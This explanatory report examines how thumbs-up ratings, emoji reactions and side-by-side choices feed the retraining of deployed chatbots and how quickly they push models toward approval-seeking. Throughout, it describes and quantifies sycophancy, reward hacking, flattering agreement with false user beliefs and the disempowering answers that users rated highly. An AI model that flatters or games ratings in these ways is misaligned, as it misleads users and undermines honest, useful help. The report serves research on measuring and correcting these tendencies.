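# How quickly user-rating signals reshape model behavior in iterative post-training

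## How a deployed chatbot is retrained on what users do

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and developers repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone.

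Post-training continues after the product launches. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists evaluation and improvement after deployment among the stages of building a model, and Meta and the coding company Cursor have described similar practices. These companies collect data from real conversations, train again, and replace the model with a newer one. Some of this data consists of user-rating signals, which are users' judgments of the model's output, such as thumbs-up clicks, emoji reactions, choices between two answers, and edits that a programmer keeps. These signals are plentiful, and they come from the product's users, whose priorities may differ from those of paid annotators.

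A rating records whether somebody liked a response, and people like responses that are warm, flattering or in agreement with them as well as ones that are correct. Training on ratings can therefore produce an approval-favoring tendency, a shift toward whatever earns good ratings beyond what accuracy or usefulness justifies. Sycophancy is the part of that tendency in which the model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or good advice. It remains unclear how many rounds of retraining pass before a model measurably favors approval, and whether retraining every day or every hour brings the shift on sooner.

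### The loop from one release to the next

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of retraining a deployed chatbot on user behavior. It describes how Meta builds the models behind the user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. OpenAI gave a shorter account of how it retrains ChatGPT in 2025, after it withdrew an update.

The loop starts with a deployed checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights that developers can test or release to users. Anthropic calls these "snapshots" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Training produces many checkpoints, few of which are released. Researchers also call the model a policy, π, which assigns a probability π(*a*|*x*) to each possible response *a* to a prompt *x*. The software draws its answer from these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.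 Retraining changes these probabilities. A model that has become more flattering assigns more probability to flattering responses than it used to, so the change is usually visible only in how often it flatters across many answers.

A company that deploys a chatbot logs its conversations with users. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and excludes business customers by default. If a user clicks thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy for Claude. When a user rates a response this way, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID and may train on it. Rated conversations are therefore an unrepresentative sample, since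 they come more from consumers than from businesses, and only from users who choose to click.

Filtering comes next, since a large service logs far more than its developers can train on. At Meta, Nie and colleagues first remove material that fails privacy and safety checks. They then thin out very similar prompts and adjust the mix so that, for example, opening turns make up at least 10 percent of the sample and no single character supplies more than 3 percent of the conversations. Paid annotators compare responses from the remaining data and sometimes rewrite them.

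Most logged responses have no rating, and neither do the new responses a model produces during training. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate a response. Some reward models predict a single reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one for Meta's general assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They took a million responses from live conversations, labeled each one by whether the user had left a heart emoji, and trained a small language model to output the probability of a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted responses in the training set to 10 percent.

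The other common kind learns from choices between two responses. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, state as follows:

P(*a*₁ preferred to *a*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*₁) − *r*(*x*, *a*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *r* is the score that the reward model assigns. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts *r* until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

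The developers now train the chatbot itself. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it good responses and adjust its weights to make similar ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, and the developers score them and adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each small adjustment to the weights is an optimizer step, which the training software computes from a batch of examples.

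Left alone, reinforcement learning would chase the score wherever it led, including into reward hacking: raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to stand for. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model π₀, typically the model that training started from. Dong and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

average reward − η × KL(π‖π₀),

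where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*)) over the responses that the current policy produces. A large η holds the policy near its starting point. A small η lets it travel further for the same gain in reward.

Candidates then face offline tests, which involve no ordinary users. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these include test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, safety evaluations, and long conversations with staff members, who report how the model feels. A candidate that passes goes into an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the new version or another version and compares what the groups do. Nie and colleagues typically give each group 10 percent of traffic and read the results after a week. If the company likes the results, it deploys the new checkpoint, users start talking to it, and logging begins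 again. Each round of collecting, training, testing and deploying is an update cycle.

Redeploying a retrained chatbot changes the data collected for the next round of training. Standard offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand, often from other models' responses. In each round of online preference learning, as Dong and colleagues describe it, developers update the policy on the data so far, sample new pairs of responses from it, obtain preference judgments on those pairs, and add them to the data. A company that keeps retraining a chatbot on its own traffic is running a slow version of this procedure with the public as raters. Its data are on-policy to the extent that the ratings concern responses from the checkpoint it is training. If one cycle makes the model warmer, users in the next cycle will rate warmer responses, and whether the drift continues depends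 on whether they still reward additional warmth.

Companies differ in what they carry from one training cycle to the next. Meta's character team starts fine-tuning from an earlier release, a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, and carries forward mainly its accumulated data and reward models. OpenAI also describes an update as new post-training on a pretrained base. Cursor adjusts the weights of the model already in use. Old behavior can persist under either approach, through the weights at Cursor and through the training data at Meta and OpenAI.

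### Where ratings enter

User feedback affects training most directly through the reward during reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues combined three scores, one for helpfulness, one for safety and one for the predicted chance that a user would give a heart. They fixed the weights of the helpfulness and safety scores at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions of the model. When that weight is above zero, user approval directly affects training, and the other scores counteract it only where they disagree with it. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

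A company can also reward the policy directly for what users do, without a reward model. Cursor's autocomplete tool, Tab, suggests code that a programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which equals *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore earns more than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The developers set this threshold by choosing the reward values, and the reward does not depend on whether the code is correct.

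Ratings can also be used earlier, to filter training data. Meta's character team uses rejection sampling. For each prompt from user traffic, a model generates several candidate responses, a reward model scores them, and the team adds the best one to the fine-tuning set if its score clears a threshold. Nie and colleagues used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation in this ranking, but not in the reinforcement-learning reward. This influence is less direct than a reward, because the ratings can only affect which of the already generated responses are selected. Still, if the warmer of two adequate answers tends to rank higher, the next model learns to imitate the warmer one.

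Finally, developers can use ratings to choose which checkpoint to ship. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its A/B tests. xAI relied on user choice at this stage for *Grok 4.1*. For two weeks in November 2025, it quietly sent preliminary builds to a growing share of traffic and ran blind pairwise comparisons on live conversations, while the reward for style and personality in training came from other AI models. Ratings used this way don't change any candidate's weights, and their influence is limited by the range of candidates. If all the candidates are equally candid, choosing among them by rating does no harm. But if a team builds each new batch of candidates around the last winner, the model's behavior can still change a lot over many releases.

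A release test can also be run before new ratings come in. Han and colleagues propose using their reward model, which predicts heart reactions, to score a candidate's responses to a fixed set of prompts. They would block any release whose average score falls, and would check helpfulness, factuality and safety separately. Past users' reactions would then help determine which model is released before current users have tried it. A company that gives ratings zero weight in the reward may therefore still be selecting for user approval through its data or its release tests.

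### Steps, cycles and days

The speed of change can be measured in optimizer steps (adjustments to the weights), update cycles (passes through the whole retraining loop), or calendar time, which is what users and regulators notice. The number of steps in a cycle and the time a cycle takes differ enormously from one company to the next.

For one iteration of Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues ran on the order of 10,000 training steps of 128 examples each, which took one to two days on 256 high-end processors. The full cycle takes longer than the training because ratings take time to accumulate and an A/B test may take a week. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year. The company's more recent pace is similar or somewhat faster. It revised the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and changed ChatGPT's default model again in May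 (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). Cursor has reported much shorter cycles of a few hours.

A model that is retrained often may change only a little each time. One product might retrain every two hours and take a single optimizer step each time, while another retrains once on 90 days of accumulated data and takes 10,000 steps. After those 90 days, the first product has completed 1,080 cycles but taken only about a tenth as many steps as the second. Counting cycles would therefore make the first seem far more heavily retrained. Step counts aren't directly comparable either, because the size of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch and the KL penalty. A noisy signal may also require a very large batch to produce a useful step. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report this need for Cursor's coding agent, whose cycles use billions of tokens, the word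 fragments that models read and write.

A faster retraining schedule makes the data fresher and leaves less time for anyone to notice problems, but neither effect determines how much the model changes.

### What would count as an answer

To find out how quickly user ratings change a model, researchers need a behavior they can measure the same way on every checkpoint. For example, they could use a fixed set of prompts in which the user asserts something false and count how often the model agrees. They also need to measure accuracy or usefulness, because a friendlier tone is not a defect if the content stays sound. The measurements from successive checkpoints can then be plotted as a curve.

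The curve alone cannot show that ratings caused the change. A company may alter the base model, the safety data and much else between releases, and OpenAI says it often tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. Isolating the effect of the ratings therefore requires a second series of checkpoints, trained in the same way but without the ratings. If *B*ₖ is the rate of the unwanted behavior after *k* cycles with ratings, and *C*ₖ is the rate after *k* cycles without them, the effect of the ratings is *B*ₖ − *C*ₖ. The number of cycles sought is the smallest *k* at which this difference exceeds measurement error and has reduced accuracy or usefulness. That number means little unless it is reported with the number of steps per cycle and the days elapsed.

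The version without ratings must exclude them from the reward, the ranking of fine-tuning examples and the choice of checkpoint; setting the reward weight to zero is not enough. Han and colleagues come close to the right comparison within a single round of training, since their candidates differ only in the weight on hearts and one has a weight of zero. Nie and colleagues cover a long series of releases, but they compare each new version with the one already in production, which came out of the same loop. Counting how many cycles ratings take to change behavior would require a series of zero-weight models like Han's, continued for as many releases as Meta's characters went through.

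## What thumbs, reactions and side-by-side choices reward

How quickly ratings change a model depends on which responses they favor and how soon a company has enough ratings to train on. Users reward correct answers, agreeable answers, long answers, warm goodbyes and conversations that were already going well, and a reward model trained on their clicks learns all of these preferences.

### What each signal records

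When users click thumbs up or down, they judge a single response on its own, and only when they feel like it. Emoji reactions are similar, such as the heart, or "Love" reaction, that users of Meta's assistant can add by holding a finger on a message. In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, so a response can win without being good. Users make these choices in OpenAI's A/B tests, while trained annotators make them for Meta's character chatbots, ranking responses by how engaging they are.

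A missing reaction is hard to interpret. The responses without a heart that Han and colleagues trained on include ones users disliked, ones they liked but didn't heart, and ones they never finished reading.

A reward model for reactions is a yes-or-no classifier. Nie and colleagues train theirs by minimizing a loss called binary cross-entropy:

L = −[*s* log σ(*u*(*x*, *a*)) + (1 − *s*) log(1 − σ(*u*(*x*, *a*)))].

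Here *x* is the conversation so far, *a* is the response, and *s* is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. The model outputs a raw score *u*, which σ turns into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Only one of the two terms applies to each example. If the model predicted a 10 percent chance of a heart and the user left one, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If the user left none, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of such responses that users hearted.

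Raising the share of hearts in the training set, as Han's team did, inflates these probabilities. Raising the share from 0.1 percent to 10 percent multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111. If the developers drop unhearted examples at random, this factor is the same for every response, so the ranking does not change.

For pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*₊) − *r*(*x*, *a*₋)),

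where *a*₊ is the response the rater chose, *a*₋ is the one the rater rejected, and *r* is the reward model's score. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two.

Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, *b*(*x*), which depends only on the conversation, and *q*(*x*, *a*), which also depends on the response. Both responses in a pair have the same *b*(*x*), so it cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one score from the other, and training doesn't teach the model to predict it. Binary cross-entropy uses the whole score, so if cheerful users leave more hearts, the model can lower its loss by recognizing cheerful users, whatever the chatbot wrote.

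Han and colleagues ran a small experiment to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected, kept one response at random from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these labels was 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. This suggests that the loss function works without pairs, but it doesn't show that real clicks would work as well, because every label still came from an annotator who had compared two responses, whereas users decide for themselves when to rate.

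Side-by-side choices are noisy too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user traffic. When they tested a reward model against one randomly chosen judgment per pair, training raised its accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 percent. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.0 percent. People often disagree about which response is more engaging, so a single choice carries little information and developers need many choices.

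### How much traffic the first cycle needs

Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages, and their training set contained 100,000 hearted responses. At that rate, collecting that many takes roughly 100 million messages.

Thumbs can be somewhat more common. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a programming assistant called Cider Chat, found ratings on about 0.6 percent of turns and in 2 percent of conversations, though this was only about 200 rated turns. Written praise is also scarce. In the conversations that *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) examined, positive feedback made up 1.25 percent of user messages, since satisfied users often leave without commenting.

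If a company wants *N* ratings, users rate a share *p* of messages, and the service handles *m* messages a day, the wait is *N*/(*pm*) days. For 100,000 ratings on a service with a million messages a day, the three rates give:

| Signal | Share of messages | Messages needed | Wait at 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, Meta's assistant | 0.1% | 100 million | 100 days |
| Thumb up or down, Cider Chat | 0.6% | 17 million | 17 days |
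| Positive written feedback | 1.25% | 8 million | 8 days |

Traffic therefore limits how soon a first cycle can start. ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If users gave hearts at the same rate as Meta's, a service of that size would collect 100,000 of them in about an hour, while a start-up with 10,000 messages a day would need 27 years. Real waits are longer because privacy and safety filters remove some of the data, but 100,000 is only the number Han's team used, and a cruder reward model might work with fewer.

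A company can avoid the wait by paying annotators, as Meta did before it launched its character chatbots, or by using behavior that every user produces. Nie and colleagues trained one model to predict whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. Another message is a plausible sign of success in social chat but a poor one for practical questions, because a user who gets a complete answer may have no reason to write back. *Reading Between the Lines* instead scores the sentiment of what programmers type next. This covers far more turns than thumbs do, but strong sentiment is still rare, with about 0.2 percent of turns extremely negative and 0.03 percent extremely positive.

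Later cycles can reuse old data, but it becomes less useful over time. One of Meta's reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons up to late September 2024, matched 72.5 percent of the choices in its newest batch but only 57.2 percent of those in the October batch (guessing would give 50 percent). After Nie and colleagues added the October data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72.1 percent. If user ratings become outdated as quickly, a company needs new ratings for every cycle, though fewer than it needed at the start.

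### Biases in the ratings

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the models they trained to predict user reactions. Each bias would let a chatbot score higher without giving better answers. The researchers describe the biases but don't measure their size.

One problem is that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then click it on the concrete answer that follows. The reward model then assigns reward to the answer but none to the question that made it possible. A policy trained on this score learns to guess what the user meant and write a long answer immediately.

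Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night. The policy learns that a warm farewell earns approval regardless of what came before. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in heart reactions. In their training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Nie's team connects this bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT.

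The balance of positive and negative ratings also differs by type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognizing the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response. How this affects the policy depends on how developers use the score. Candidate responses to the same prompt share most of the advantage that comes from conversation type, so comparing them with each other largely removes it. But with a fixed threshold, such as the one in Meta's rejection sampling, the best response passes more often in conversations of the favored type, so the next model trains on more of those conversations. A response might also score higher by imitating the favored type, for example by answering a practical question affectionately.

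Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. If the user already sounded pleased, almost any next response scored well. This makes the score bad at separating good responses from poor ones within a conversation, so superficial differences can more easily decide the ranking. If a company trained on whole conversations, the policy could also learn to put the user in a good mood early.

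Han and colleagues also found that hearts are biased against refusals. Users rarely leave one when the chatbot declines a request, even if declining is correct, so a policy trained on hearts alone would learn to comply. The team tried filtering such refusals out of the training data, saw only marginal improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead.

These biases can make a model less accurate even if users don't prefer false answers. When Han's team read hearted messages, they found encouraging messages, pleasant endings and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. The reward model trained to predict hearts scored a random hearted response above a random unhearted one 85 percent of the time. But it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

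### Whether people reward agreement

The best-known evidence that raters favor agreement comes from an analysis of paid crowd-workers' choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from data that Anthropic had used to train assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a model of the workers' choices:

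P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ).

The value φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly that feature predicts the choice. The estimation method pulls each weight toward zero unless the data support a nonzero value.

The fitted model predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, say from 50 to 56 percent. An effect that small hardly matters in one comparison, but it can influence training because it recurs across thousands.

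Sharma, Tong and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and compared responses that corrected the user with responses that convincingly agreed. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe in that the researchers had picked each agreeing response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, but lenient in that the crowd-workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

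Newer studies ask people to rate chatbots that agree or disagree with them personally. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, in both hypothetical scenarios and live chats. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

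People make similar choices when they can try the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side choice in a real product would record their preference without the reason for it.

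More flattery does not keep earning more approval, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to be objective, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline with no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one version. On five-point scales, their satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the baseline. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the baseline.

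The instructions changed agreement and tone together, so the experiment doesn't show whether people disliked disagreement or just the objective version's tone. In a separate test with 198 people, all the versions gave feedback on draft emails. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably, so users were rating, at least in part, how the conversation felt.

Ratings may fall when flattery becomes obvious. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people judge responses to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell at the two sycophantic levels. In most conditions, people also found the most flattering responses less warm.

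These results suggest that average approval rises quickly as responses go from critical to agreeable, then flattens or drops. If so, ratings should change a blunt model faster than one that is already agreeable, and their effect should weaken over successive cycles. But the average hides large differences between people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating and wanted it to get to the point, while people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation. A survey gives both groups equal weight, whereas voluntary reactions reflect only the people who click. At Meta, hearts cluster in areas such as personal writing and bonding with the AI.

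The largest study of real thumbs ratings is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers used an automated classifier to find conversations with "disempowerment potential," meaning that the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Examples include confirming that someone is being persecuted and scripting messages to a partner word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This shows that users were not penalizing the risky behavior in their ratings, but not that the behavior caused the approval, because the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful response.

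A reward model built from other data may not share this weakness to the same degree. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the preference model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. Picking from larger samples did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers, whereas raw thumbs ratings favored them. The effect of a training cycle therefore depends heavily on how much of the reward comes from thumbs.

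### What the ratings get right

Companies have good reasons to use ratings despite these problems. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up model correlated highly with the reward model trained on annotators' choices and gave similar results when comparing chatbot versions. User reactions evidently contain much of the same information about quality as annotators' choices, along with the biases.

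Ratings are also somewhat related to whether people keep using a product. Han and colleagues compared reactions on a person's first day with Meta's assistant against retention, defined as being active between 8 and 14 days later. After controlling for the number of prompts sent and several other factors, they found that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses with a heart went with 8 percent higher odds of retention. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. For someone with a 40 percent chance of staying, 8 percent higher odds means a chance of about 42 percent. The link is modest, considering that a 10-point increase is a hundred times the average rate of hearts.

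The link between leaving hearts and coming back is also only a correlation, since people who already like the assistant may do both. And retention is weak evidence of usefulness, because people in the 2025 experiments were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot.

Thumbs-down is probably more trustworthy than thumbs-up, but it depends on the user noticing the fault. In the Claude data, Sharma, McCain and colleagues separated conversations where harm seemed possible from those where it seemed to have happened. Thumbs-up rates were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments in ways they often said they regretted, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

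## How far one training round moves a model, and when rounds add up

How flattering a model becomes depends partly on whether ratings favor flattery. It also depends on how tightly the KL penalty holds the model to its reference in each training round and, over several rounds, on what carries over from one round to the next.

### The effect of one round

As described earlier, training with a KL penalty aims to maximize

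average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the penalty strength that the earlier formula called η. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, state the exact solution:

π₁(*a*|*x*) = π₀(*a*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by solving it for π₀ and substituting the result into the first expression. The rewards cancel, leaving β log *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π‖π₁). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence in the second is positive unless π equals π₁, so π₁ maximizes the expression.

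Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. If we compare two responses to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels:

π₁(*a*)/π₁(*b*) = π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β).

In other words, one round multiplies the odds of an approved response over a rival by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose people ask a chatbot for its opinion of a mediocre business plan. Ten percent of its answers are flattering, the rest are candid, and every flattering answer scores 0.5β higher than every candid one. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. One round multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which raises them to 0.183, so 15.5 percent of answers are now flattering.

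How far a round moves a response's share also depends on where that share starts. The same round would raise a 1 percent share to 1.6 percent and a 50 percent share to 62 percent. A response that the reference model never produces stays at zero, because multiplying zero still gives zero.

Small preferences can have large effects if the penalty is weak. In the crowd-worker data described earlier, the largest effect of a single feature was to raise the probability that a response was preferred from about 50 to 56 percent, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. This is the gap in the example if β is 0.48, but if β were 0.1, one round would take flattery from 10 to 55 percent.

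These figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum, that the model's weights can represent it, and that all the answers in each group score the same. Real training often stops well short of the optimum, so the formula is best read as describing the point toward which a round pulls the model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a β of 0.0001, at which a reward gap of 0.001 would multiply the odds by 22,000. With a penalty that weak, the change is limited mainly by the number and size of the optimizer steps, and they took 6,000 steps per round.

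### When training raises agreement

Real responses do not fall into two groups with uniform scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case for RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They consider prompts in which the user implies something false, and divide the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let *p* be the share that agree before training. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) over the agreeing responses, and *m*₀ the average over the correcting ones. Then

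change in the share that agree = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*.

(That paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty's strength, so its formulas look slightly different.) This result is a special case of a theorem about any behavior that researchers can score. The change in the behavior's average score equals the covariance between the score and exp(*r*/β) among the reference model's responses, divided by *Z*. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases any behavior that tends to accompany a high reward.

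So agreement rises when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀ and falls when it is smaller. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), a model that almost always corrects the user will change little at first, even if the reward favors agreement.

When the KL penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards of agreeing responses and corrections is enough to predict whether training will increase agreement, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 percent of agreeing responses score 0 and 5 percent score 4, for an average of 0.2. Training reduces agreement at a β of 4 but increases it at a β of 1, because the rare high scores then dominate *m*₁. A company could therefore see sycophancy fall in a first round with a strong penalty, then rise with the same reward model after it loosens the penalty.

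The reward gap comes from the comparisons that trained the reward model, specifically pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects. Each pair has some log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses receive the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones. If raters pick agreement 60 percent of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 1 percent of the time on the tenth, they choose agreement in most comparisons, yet the reward model will on average favor correction.

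They also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses. A rater who shares the misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. This matters for user-rating signals because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions, while annotators often judge answers to someone else's.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are by adding a wrong belief or an objection from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored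 higher and fell on the others.

Changes like these may not show up in an overall sycophancy score. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 families of open models and measured how far each yielded to a user's opinion or pushback. Average sycophancy rose at some training stages and fell at others, with no common pattern across families. But the particular questions on which a released model yields emerged during post-training, and the checkpoint from preference optimization predicted most of them. A company that tracks only the average could miss that a model has become more sycophantic on a third of its prompts and less so on the rest.

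Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim:

λ = max(0, β log(*m*₁/*m*₀)).

If flattery counts as agreement in the business-plan example, λ is 0.5β, which cancels the gap and leaves the share at 10 percent. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise have produced. The correction is therefore meant to preserve the other benefits of training. It prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what is already present.

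Calculating a separate penalty λ for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false premise. Both versions need a detector that recognizes explicit and implied agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman found in earlier experiments that such a penalty reduced sycophancy when developers used it to choose among several responses. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much usefulness the minimal version of their penalty would preserve in practice.

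### One round at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows what one round did to a chatbot with real users. Han and colleagues trained the three versions mentioned earlier (heart weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3) from an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each for about 10,000 optimizer steps. For each prompt, the current policy generated four responses, and the team trained it on the best one with a KL penalty.

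The team then compared the versions in an A/B test, with each answering at least a million prompts. The version with no weight on hearts received about 1,000 hearts per million responses, and the other two received about 1,097 and 1,280.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
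| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts, which fits the bias toward farewells described earlier. In the worst cases, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear.

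Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent and 16 percent. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.07 points means that annotators would choose the answer from the version without hearts about 52 percent of the time, and a drop of 0.25 points raises that to about 56 percent.

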